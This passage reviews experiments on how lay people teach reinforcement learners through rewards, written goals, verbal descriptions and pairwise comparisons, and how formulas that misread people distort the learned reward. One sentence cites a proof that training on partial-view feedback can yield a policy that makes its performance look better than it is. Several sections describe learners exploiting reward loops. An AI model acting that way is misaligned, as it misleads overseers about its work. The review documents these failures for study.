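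In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task around this difference. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and should reach a house in the top right by going up the left side and along the top. It should avoid the other four squares, which are garden. In the main experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

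One revealing route goes along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. With each move scored from −1 to 1, people gave the whole route an average total of 1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave it a net reward. When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. This supports taking the positive total at face value, since it would mean little if people thought a scolding hurts more than praise pleases.

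Ho, Cushman and colleagues added several checks in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Half of the 80 new participants used a scale of purely physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used a scale of only words. Loops that gave the learner a net reward appeared in 36 of 40 cases with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

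In another experiment, 41 people taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. After it had performed perfectly for seven days of game time, the average total for the long loop had fallen to 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teachers seem to wean a learner off rewards, as the reinforcement hypothesis suggests, but they were still giving correct steps along the path 0.43 on average.

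In the most direct test, 540 people trained programs that learned from their feedback. Each program was presented as a dog that had to stay on a path and enter a house. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they reliably taught the whole task only to the two that treated feedback as evidence. Results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet.

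A simulated teacher taught all six algorithms, including the reward-maximising ones, by punishing wrong moves and giving a reward only for reaching the house. Human teachers didn't move towards this approach with the reward-maximising programs, and rewarded them at least as much as the others for steps along the way. In general, people had less success teaching the algorithms that were better at finding reward, much as larger neural networks led to worse results for commuters in Pan and colleagues' highway simulation.

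This doesn't necessarily conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers punished more when the program was far-sighted. A pacing learner makes more wrong moves, so a teacher will punish it more often even if they score every move by the same rule.

There is strong evidence against pure reinforcement but weaker evidence for the communication hypothesis in its simplest form. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the main experiment by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. Perhaps they meant to teach the learner to stay on the path first and to reach the house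 later.

It also makes sense for a learner to treat rewards as messages. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a toddler trying to open a box. Her mother smiles at the attempt, then leaves the room. A learner that only wanted smiles would give up, since no more are coming. The child keeps trying because she took the smile to mean that she was on the way to opening the box. In the researchers' account, feedback carries information about an action's *value*, the future reward the action leads to.

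A far-sighted program goes wrong in the loop because it counts the same future several times. A teacher who gives 1 for a step has already taken into account that the step leads towards the goal, but the program also adds up the numbers for all the later steps.

### What silence means

People often give no feedback, which a standard algorithm records as a zero. Peng, Loftin and colleagues point out in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (2015) that silence can mean "try something else" or "carry on", depending on the teacher's habits.

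Suppose a learner gives an action a 50% chance of being correct, and the teacher never misjudges actions. If the teacher rewards 90% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of incorrect ones, silence follows 10% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones, so an action met with silence has a 90% chance of being incorrect. If the teacher instead punishes 90% of incorrect actions and rewards only 10% of correct ones, an action met with silence has a 90% chance of being correct. Peng and colleagues had earlier built a program that estimates a teacher's habits from feedback on actions already known to be correct, then uses that estimate to interpret silence.

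In a 2015 experiment by Peng and colleagues, 30 online workers trained a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks. In about four out of five training sessions, people mostly gave no feedback after either correct or incorrect actions. In most of the rest, they usually punished mistakes but didn't respond to correct actions. Few rewarded most correct actions, although that had been common in the team's earlier dog-training experiments. The researchers think the difference arose because this dog often behaved correctly without help.

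Twenty-six of the 30 people also switched strategy at least once, often falling silent after the dog had succeeded, apparently to see whether it could do the task by itself. A program that learns a teacher's strategy at the start and then treats it as fixed will misinterpret that silence.

People also differ when they score whole trajectories instead of single steps. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated complete trajectories of a simulated robot arm. They used the rating scale in very different ways, and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Policies trained on these ratings still came close to the performance of policies trained on simulated ratings.

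### Two other ways to read the numbers

If people consistently mean something other than reward when they give feedback, the problem may be the algorithm that treats it as reward. Specialists also write reward functions that reward a learner for going in loops, so teaching lay people about reinforcement learning might not stop them from doing the same. Two families of algorithms interpret the numbers people give differently.

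TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats each number from the trainer as a complete judgment of an action. Because people take time to react, the program first spreads each number over the last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts the person's feedback for any action in any state, and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback, without considering later consequences. The rationale, according to *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018), is that a human trainer already has the long-term effects in mind. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes this as an assumption, which fails if the trainer hasn't thought ahead.

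The method can work quickly. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which combined it with a neural network, nine people each played two games of a bowling video game and then trained a program for 15 minutes. Every program matched or beat its trainer's average score. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, concludes that trainers need not be good at a task to teach it. Nine people and one game are weak evidence for a general rule, and good results are easy to recognise in bowling.

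COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, treats the number a person gives as an *advantage*, which is how much more return to expect after an action than after what the learner usually does. A step forwards has a positive advantage for a beginner but none for an expert who would have taken it anyway. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, reports that people's feedback depends on how well the learner is doing at the time. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the evidence came from showing people a series of good, average and bad policies and tracking their responses.

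In COACH's basic update, a positive number makes the action just taken more likely in that state, and a negative number makes it less likely. The program must also allow for the teacher's reaction time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second, compared with a fifth of a second in the original work. In the three-step example, the teacher's numbers make steps forwards more likely and steps back less likely, so the learner goes to the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026) also holds that feedback of this kind is mathematically different from a reward and is better represented as an advantage.

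Neither interpretation fits every teacher's feedback. Ho and colleagues' teachers were still giving 0.43 per step after seven perfect days, whereas praise would have stopped once the learner had mastered the task if feedback were exactly an advantage. Both methods also have trouble with the feedback from the 16 people who rewarded every move onto the path. If a step back along the path earns as much as a step forwards, a program that treats each number as a judgement of the action has no basis for choosing the step forwards.

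A designer also can't know in advance which kind of feedback a new user will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn poor behaviour from ordinary rewards, from simple judgements of whether an action was right, and even from the advantages it was built for. They proved that a modified version, which learns from complete episodes, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

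### From small grids to larger tasks

Failures are easier to diagnose on a small grid because everyone knows the best route. When a dog fails to reach the house, researchers can check whether the teacher gave the wrong rewards or the algorithm failed to maximise them, which they could not do for a drive through traffic. They can also show that better rewards would have worked, as Ho and colleagues did with simulated teachers.

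A method that works on a small grid may fail on a larger task. Knox and Stone's far-sighted program recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. A realistic task has far too many states for that, so they also tried a program that concentrated on squares near its current position. This program took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the earlier one. Knox and Stone again suspect that the surplus of praise was the cause. Squares near the start soon acquired positive values while unvisited ones stayed at zero, so the program kept returning to squares it had already visited.

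The tasks are also unusually easy to judge, because the teacher can see the whole board and each step clearly goes towards the goal or away from it. They are short too. Peng and colleagues' participants needed 12 minutes on average, and Ho and colleagues' learners had ten days of at most ten steps each. By contrast, a passenger in a self-driving car who dislikes a sudden stop may not find out for several seconds whether it prevented a collision, and over months of use might get better at giving feedback or stop giving it. The 2017 COACH paper includes a physical robot that learned several behaviours from a trainer, but this was a case study and did not compare ordinary users.

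In the kitchen, grid and virtual-dog experiments, the researchers also chose the goal and told participants what it was. The results therefore concern how well people convey a goal that someone else has stated clearly, whereas a passenger who asks for a safe, quick drive first has to decide what that means.

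## Experiments in which lay people write goals, rewards or descriptions

A person can describe what they want in writing before a learner starts training, instead of reacting to its every move. Specialists normally write this description for reinforcement learning systems. Several experiments have tested whether lay people can write it too, and whether they do better with some formats than with others.

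### The same behaviour as a goal and as a table of rewards

Rani and colleagues, who formally define an objective as correct as long as an optimal solution can produce the target behaviour, also ran a user study with 15 people recruited online. They gave each participant three tasks. In one, a robot moves a suitcase; in another, a robot rearranges blocks on a table; and in the third, a battery-powered car has to collect a passenger, drop them off and recharge. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

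Participants watched a video of the behaviour and then specified it as a goal and as rewards, in random order. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the rewards, they filled in a table with a score for each pair of fact and action. A practice example gave the robot 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers marked the goals by comparing them with their own list of facts. They marked the rewards by computing the best behaviour under each participant's table and checking it against the video.

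They expected goals to be easier to get right. In the main study, rewards came out well ahead, and two follow-up versions found little or no difference:

| Version | People | Answers per format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that showed which facts became false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

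### Steps mistaken for goals

The most common error was listing an intermediate step as part of the final goal. In the suitcase video, the robot picks the suitcase up, carries it and puts it down. Some participants included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal because they had seen it happen. But the robot can't finish with the suitcase both in its hand and on the floor, so no plan achieves that goal. The paper's results table labels all the wrong goals as incomplete, but according to its text, 75% of them contained incorrect facts and almost none left facts out.

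The same habit does little harm in a table of rewards. If someone gives 10 points for picking up the suitcase and 50 if it is in the right place at the end of the task, the robot still earns the most points by delivering it.

In the second version, animations in the videos showed when each fact stopped being true, and the share of correct goals rose from 18% to 73%. This fits the explanation that people had lost track of which facts still held at the end. But the evidence is weak because only five people took part and their rewards improved too.

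A much larger experiment found the same error. Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, asked 409 people to program a simulated household robot with one of four visual interfaces. Fewer than 8% had any experience with reinforcement learning. In the goal-only interface, people stated their goals and marked each one as high, medium or low priority. The program converted these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. The researchers avoided asking for numbers because they expected lay people to struggle with them.

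About 60% of the goal-only programs worked, compared with 72% of those in which people listed the robot's actions in order. Among the people who got the goals wrong, 34% had written a goal for every step, and a fifth had stated a goal that contradicted the outcome the robot would detect. The robot had no memory and could sense only the room it was in, which is easy to forget when looking at a plan of the whole house.

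Part of the trouble may be that a list of final facts is a poor format for what people have in mind. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them. In one, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. You can't tell from the final state of the room whether the player stayed on the rug. The researchers translated every game by hand into a program that computes a score, using a language that has terms for "then" and "until". In a language like that, "hold the suitcase, then put it down" would be a valid goal. But the participants described their games in ordinary English, and the researchers doubt that their translations kept everything.

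### How far "equally capable" goes

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are "equally capable" of specifying and interpreting reward functions and goals. When specifying them, participants often failed in both formats. Even in the follow-up versions, roughly a third of the answers were wrong.

The samples are also too small to establish that the two formats are equal. Ten correct answers out of 15, as in the third version, are consistent with a true success rate between about 38% and 88%. In the main study, where rewards did better, the marking was more lenient towards them. Four of the 21 reward tables marked correct gave other behaviours the same score as the one in the video, whereas a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Without those four, rewards would still have been correct 38% of the time, about twice as often as goals.

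People wrote correct rewards more often without actions to attach scores to (67% of the time) than with them (47%), and the people without them had only the suitcase task to do. These figures don't support the inference Rani and colleagues draw from the third version, that attaching scores to actions had helped people write rewards.

A more serious limitation is that the tasks were deterministic and the robots couldn't get stuck in the loops that lay trainers often created when they rewarded learners step by step. Suppose the robot could pick up the suitcase and put it down repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the table with 10 points for picking up the suitcase and 50 for finishing would give a return of about 58.5 for a delivery and about 502.5 for picking it up and putting it down forever. A table that passes the test could therefore lead a robot to repeat this loop instead of delivering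 the suitcase. The study also had no gambles, so it couldn't show whether people would choose numbers that match their attitude to risk.

Not all the participants were novices. Five of the 15 in the main study had taken a course in AI, and three rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert.

### Extra detail, effort and confidence

People more often included unnecessary details than left out necessary ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In the main study, six of the eight correct goals and 16 of the 21 correct reward tables contained more than the task needed, as did every correct answer in the follow-ups. The interface probably encouraged this, since it displayed all the facts and people only had to pick from them.

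People seem more likely to leave out facts they have to think of themselves. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports that people who used plain language often didn't fully specify where objects should go. Writing the rules in a formal language didn't solve the problem, and rules that a program inferred from people's demonstrations had an advantage over rules people wrote directly.

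Specifying rewards took more work than specifying goals. Rani and colleagues' participants rated the mental demand, on a scale from 0 to 20, at 9.4 on average for goals and 12.7 for rewards. They spent 82 seconds on a goal and 149 seconds on a table of rewards. The tests behind these comparisons treat 45 answers from 15 people as independent, so they somewhat overstate the certainty, but the difference in time is large. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive.

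Participants were also more confident about their goals than their rewards. They rated their own performance at an average of 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards on a scale from 0 to 20, although their goals were correct less than half as often. A designer who asked users which format they liked would have chosen goals, which failed more often in the main study.

Another 15 people did the task in reverse. They saw a correct goal or table of rewards and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in workload or time. So people who often can't write a correct reward function may still be able to check a simple one that someone else has written.

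However, picking one video out of three is an easy test, since guessing would succeed a third of the time. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose harder ones. People would explain in their own words how a robot makes decisions, pick out the features it uses from a longer list and weight them, or demonstrate the best behaviour. The last test gives partial credit based on how much of the best possible reward the demonstration earns. The paper describes a planned experiment and has no results.

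### Telling a learner what to do or what is valuable

In ordinary speech, people can give an *instruction*, which names an action to take, or a *description*, which gives information about what is valuable. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each is more useful and then tested whether people choose accordingly.

The example is mushroom picking. A mushroom's value is the sum of a number for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and a number for its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1), so there are nine kinds, worth between −3 and 3. A learner visits one or more patches, each with three different kinds, and takes one mushroom from each patch. A guide knows the values but sees only the first patch, and can make one statement before the learner sets off. The *horizon*, H, is the number of patches the learner will visit, which measures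 how long the learner will act without further help.

In the model, the guide prefers statements that earn the learner more reward:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a random patch

The learner takes the words literally. If the guide names a mushroom, the learner picks that mushroom when it is available and otherwise picks at random. If the guide gives the value of a feature, the learner strongly favours mushrooms with that feature, or avoids them if the value is negative. It assumes that all other features are worth zero on average.

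Suppose the first patch has three red mushrooms, one spotted, one solid and one striped, worth 1, 0 and −1. "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. In a random later patch, there is a one in three chance of finding that kind again. Otherwise the learner picks at random among the other kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. The instruction therefore earns

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25

in each later patch. "Green is worth 2" is no help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but 64 of the 84 possible patches have at least one. With the learner from the model, the results are:

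| Statement | Reward in this patch | Reward in a random patch | Usefulness, H = 1 | Usefulness, H = 2 | Usefulness, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

An instruction is best for a single patch. For two patches, it's better to describe a feature of the mushroom in view, and for four, a feature that isn't in view. Descriptions work better across many situations because each one applies to more of them. An instruction covers one of the nine kinds of mushroom, while a description of a colour's value covers three.

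*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that used only simulations, found that guides who could give either instructions or descriptions gave only descriptions once the horizon was longer than two. The advantage of instructions at short horizons grows with the number of mushrooms in a patch, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

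### What people chose to say

In the experiment, 99 people acted as guides, each advising 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides chose their statements from drop-down menus and never found out how the tourists did. Most preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. According to the paper's appendix, 93 of the 99 used both kinds of statement.

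A guide who cared only about the tourist's reward would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots were worth 2 to make sure that the tourist picked the spotted mushroom. The participants departed from the model in this one respect, almost always choosing true values. This resembles the earlier finding that people who hand out rewards treat them as messages, and it helps a learner that takes a description at face value.

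Instructions were harder to learn from. A learner that took all 2,772 statements literally would average 0.79 per mushroom in future patches, where perfect choices would average 1.75. Sumers and colleagues compared it with a learner that reasons backwards, inferring the values and horizon that would have led a guide to choose each statement. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly of the patch in view, but it still gives some evidence about the mushroom's features. This learner averaged 0.94. All of the gain came from instructions, whose average value rose by 0.42, while that of descriptions fell slightly. A learner that wrongly assumed every guide was thinking only of the present patch averaged 0.83.

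If the model is right, a car should treat a passenger's "turn left here" as advice about one junction, and "I'd rather avoid motorways" as information about future journeys too. Consistent with this, Ayalew and colleagues found that when a toy could be in any room of the house, people's goals produced working programs more often than their if-then rules did.

But the mushroom guides had an easier job than the passenger. The researchers had taught them the exact value of every feature, excluded those who failed a quiz on the values, and let the rest look them up at any time. Each choice also stood alone, so there were no trajectories to plan or loops to fall into. The experiment shows that people can choose a suitable way to pass on values they know precisely, but few people know their own wishes that precisely.

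### Describing one's own wishes

People's descriptions are less informative when the preferences are their own. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had stated how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and safety, and had then rated answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other people perceived as strong on it. But their priorities didn't predict how they responded to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. Concrete requests were more reliable. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. A reward function has to be based on something measurable, so "keep it short" is more useful to a designer than "be factual".

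Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written descriptions of people's preferences with their choices. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then describe their preferences for an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, which would choose on their behalf. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. They then made 13 new choices. The agent correctly predicted 65% of these with no information about the person, 71% with the written description, and 74% with the earlier choices. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the description's accuracy.

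Much of the shortfall seems to come from how people write their descriptions. When Claude wrote a description based on a person's earlier choices, an agent that read it predicted 73% of choices. The gap between descriptions and choices was wider for people whose choices more often violated expected utility theory, for instance by breaking the independence condition that a reward function requires. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

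People also could not tell whether an agent would serve them better by acting on their description or on their past choices. They had to choose between the two, and among those for whom one source did better, 56% picked the better source, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

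## Experiments in which lay people compare behaviours and a program infers the reward

Ellis and Huang's agent predicted people's lottery choices slightly better from their earlier choices than from their written descriptions. Robotics researchers also rely on choices, showing a person two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. A program then searches for the reward function that best accounts for the answers, and a learner trains on it. The person never has to give a number. But the program needs a formula for how likely a person with a given reward function is to choose each clip, and a wrong formula can lead to a wrong reward function.

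### Two formulas for the same answer

The usual formula assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher sum of rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of A − sum of B))

If the two clips' rewards have equal sums, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. A clip whose sum is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose sum is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The program starts with a guess at the rewards, calculates how probable people's actual answers would be under that guess, then adjusts the rewards to make those answers as probable as possible. Developers of language models use the same formula, usually with a single reply in place of each clip.

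Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Call the highest return available from a state its *value*. If chance plays no part, the *regret* of a clip is

regret = value of first state − (sum of rewards in the clip + value of last state)

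A clip without mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The rival formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose it starts ten moves from its destination, so the value of its starting position is 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on the last one. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination.

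| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Value of last state | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |
| Chance of being chosen, by summed reward | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Most people would presumably choose B. The formulas would agree if both clips continued to the end of the task, so they conflict because people see only fragments.

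### Which formula fits people better

Knox and colleagues taught 50 online participants the rules of a delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. They then measured how well each formula predicted answers not used to fit it. The regret formula gave people's actual answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss.

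That small advantage mattered when answers were scarce. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than summed reward did, but with 180 or more, both always did. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected specifically to help summed reward. Without that batch, summed reward produced worse driving than random moves.

The regret formula assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true of people who know less about the task. They made the delivery game hard enough that participants often couldn't work out the best route, but the regret formula still performed better.

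### What unlimited answers can't reveal

If people do choose by summed reward and both clips have the same number of moves, adding 2 to the reward for every move raises both sums equally. In the example, the sums become 4 and 3 instead of −2 and −3, and the predicted chance of choosing A is still 73%. But each ordinary move now gives a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the learner does best by driving around forever. Knox and colleagues point out that no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. They suspect this is partly why researchers often make every run the same length, which removes the incentive to delay.

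They also proved that comparisons of outcomes can fail to reveal a person's attitude to risk. For example, a safe action might earn 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Yet the risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. For the same reason, such comparisons don't reveal how large a crash penalty should be. Someone who judges by regret compares decisions rather than outcomes, so their answers show whether the gamble is worthwhile.

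Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers, the regret formula always recovers a reward function with the right set of optimal policies, provided that people answer by regret. If people answer by regret but the program uses summed reward, it learns each action's advantage under the best policy instead of its reward. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all the others score less. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case.

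### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

Both formulas also assume that the person knows how the environment works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested what happens when people's beliefs about it change. In a randomised trial, 211 people, most of them undergraduates, helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. One group read that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe. The other read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Both groups had the same goal, and participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether the ground was really slippery.

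Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a planned route to new positions, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. The researchers measured how closely this feedback matched the best routes for slippery ground. The warning moved feedback towards those routes by about one standard deviation, based on the sum of the reported effects. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

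Beliefs may not explain the whole effect. The slipping ratings accounted for about 56% of the shift when the pictures showed dry grass and about 33% when they showed ice. A single question may have measured people's beliefs poorly. Some participants may also have taken the text as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted, although it was worded as a description to avoid this. Because the researchers randomised the text rather than the beliefs, the evidence for the role of beliefs is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

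Shaheen and colleagues did not fit reward functions to the feedback, but a small calculation shows how a person's mistaken belief could distort the inferred reward. Suppose someone wants Elfie to arrive quickly and unhurt, and a program already has the correct penalty of 1 per step. The detour takes four more steps than the route along the edge. The ground along the edge is stable, but the person thinks it's slippery and chooses the detour 90% of the time. Under the summed-reward formula, a 90% preference means the detour's return is higher by 2.2. Since the detour's extra steps lower its return by 4, the program has to put an extra penalty totalling 6.2 on the squares along the edge, when the correct extra penalty is zero.

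Ten answers would give a rough estimate of the 6.2, and a million would give it almost exactly. More answers reduce the random error, but not an error that every answer contains. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly separates two sources of error when the learner, rather than the person, has the wrong model of the world. The mismatch adds its own term to the error in the reward, alongside the usual error from having a limited number of answers.

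### How much a wrong model of the person matters

A program can be wrong about more than a person's beliefs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because they can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both products properly will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot learns nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

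People may also see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Your AI Deceives You* that, under certain conditions, training on their feedback is guaranteed to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, takes unnecessary steps to make a good impression, or both.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of how people choose harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A program using the standard model, which assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one. A program with the right model of short-sightedness would not make that inference.

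No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for programs that learn from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They proved that a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. Their construction is contrived, however, because it makes the person behave oddly at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved a more encouraging result:

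expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive constant that depends on how people's choices respond to rewards. The result also assumes, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this assumption fails, but it held for many of the natural biases they tested. When the assumption holds, a better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error.

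### What the learner will be able to do

A passenger may understand the road perfectly and still misjudge how well the car drives. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but the inland road is better for one that sometimes swerves. The regret formula compares each clip with the best possible driving. Dandekar and colleagues instead compare it with the driving that the person expects from the car after training.

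They also work out what raters ought to expect. Of all the possible ways to answer a fixed set of pairs, one produces the best policy after training, and the ideal beliefs are those that would lead a rater to give those answers. For example, suppose a safe road earns 0, while a risky road leads to a junction where one turn earns 10 and the other loses 10. A rater should prefer the risky road only if the trained car will take the turn that earns 10 more than half the time. Raters should assume perfect driving if they can give unlimited answers without mistakes and the car can learn the best policy. Otherwise that assumption may be too optimistic.

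No rater can follow this advice exactly, because it requires knowing how training will turn out, which depends partly on the answers. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal may require knowledge nobody has. They show that, in a simple setting with single-step clips and error-free answers, if a rater misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in return. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a misjudgement of 1 point could therefore reduce the return by up to 100 points.

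They tested the theory on a grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. The learner took a random action some of the time, and simulated raters made different assumptions about how often. The table gives the average return after training:

| Rater's assumption | No random actions | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
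| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the learner took 10% of its actions at random, raters who assumed it would make no errors did better than raters who correctly assumed 10%.

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to test whether such beliefs affect real people, and analysed the answers of 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who saw the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from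 the one that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

Watching a car hit obstacles in the crash video might instead have made people care more about safety without changing their opinion of this particular car. Participants who saw the video did describe the car's abilities less favourably, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the alternative. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the learner's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds.

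### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to change how people answer to fit whichever formula the program used. They first taught all participants the rewards in the delivery game. Then they tried three methods: showing each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, training people to calculate one of these quantities, and rewording the question. Each result in the table is a comparison with a control group.

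| Method | Formula | People in the group | Did answers fit the formula better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
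| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | No significant change | Yes |

Displaying the quantities is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already have the reward function and wouldn't need to ask anyone.

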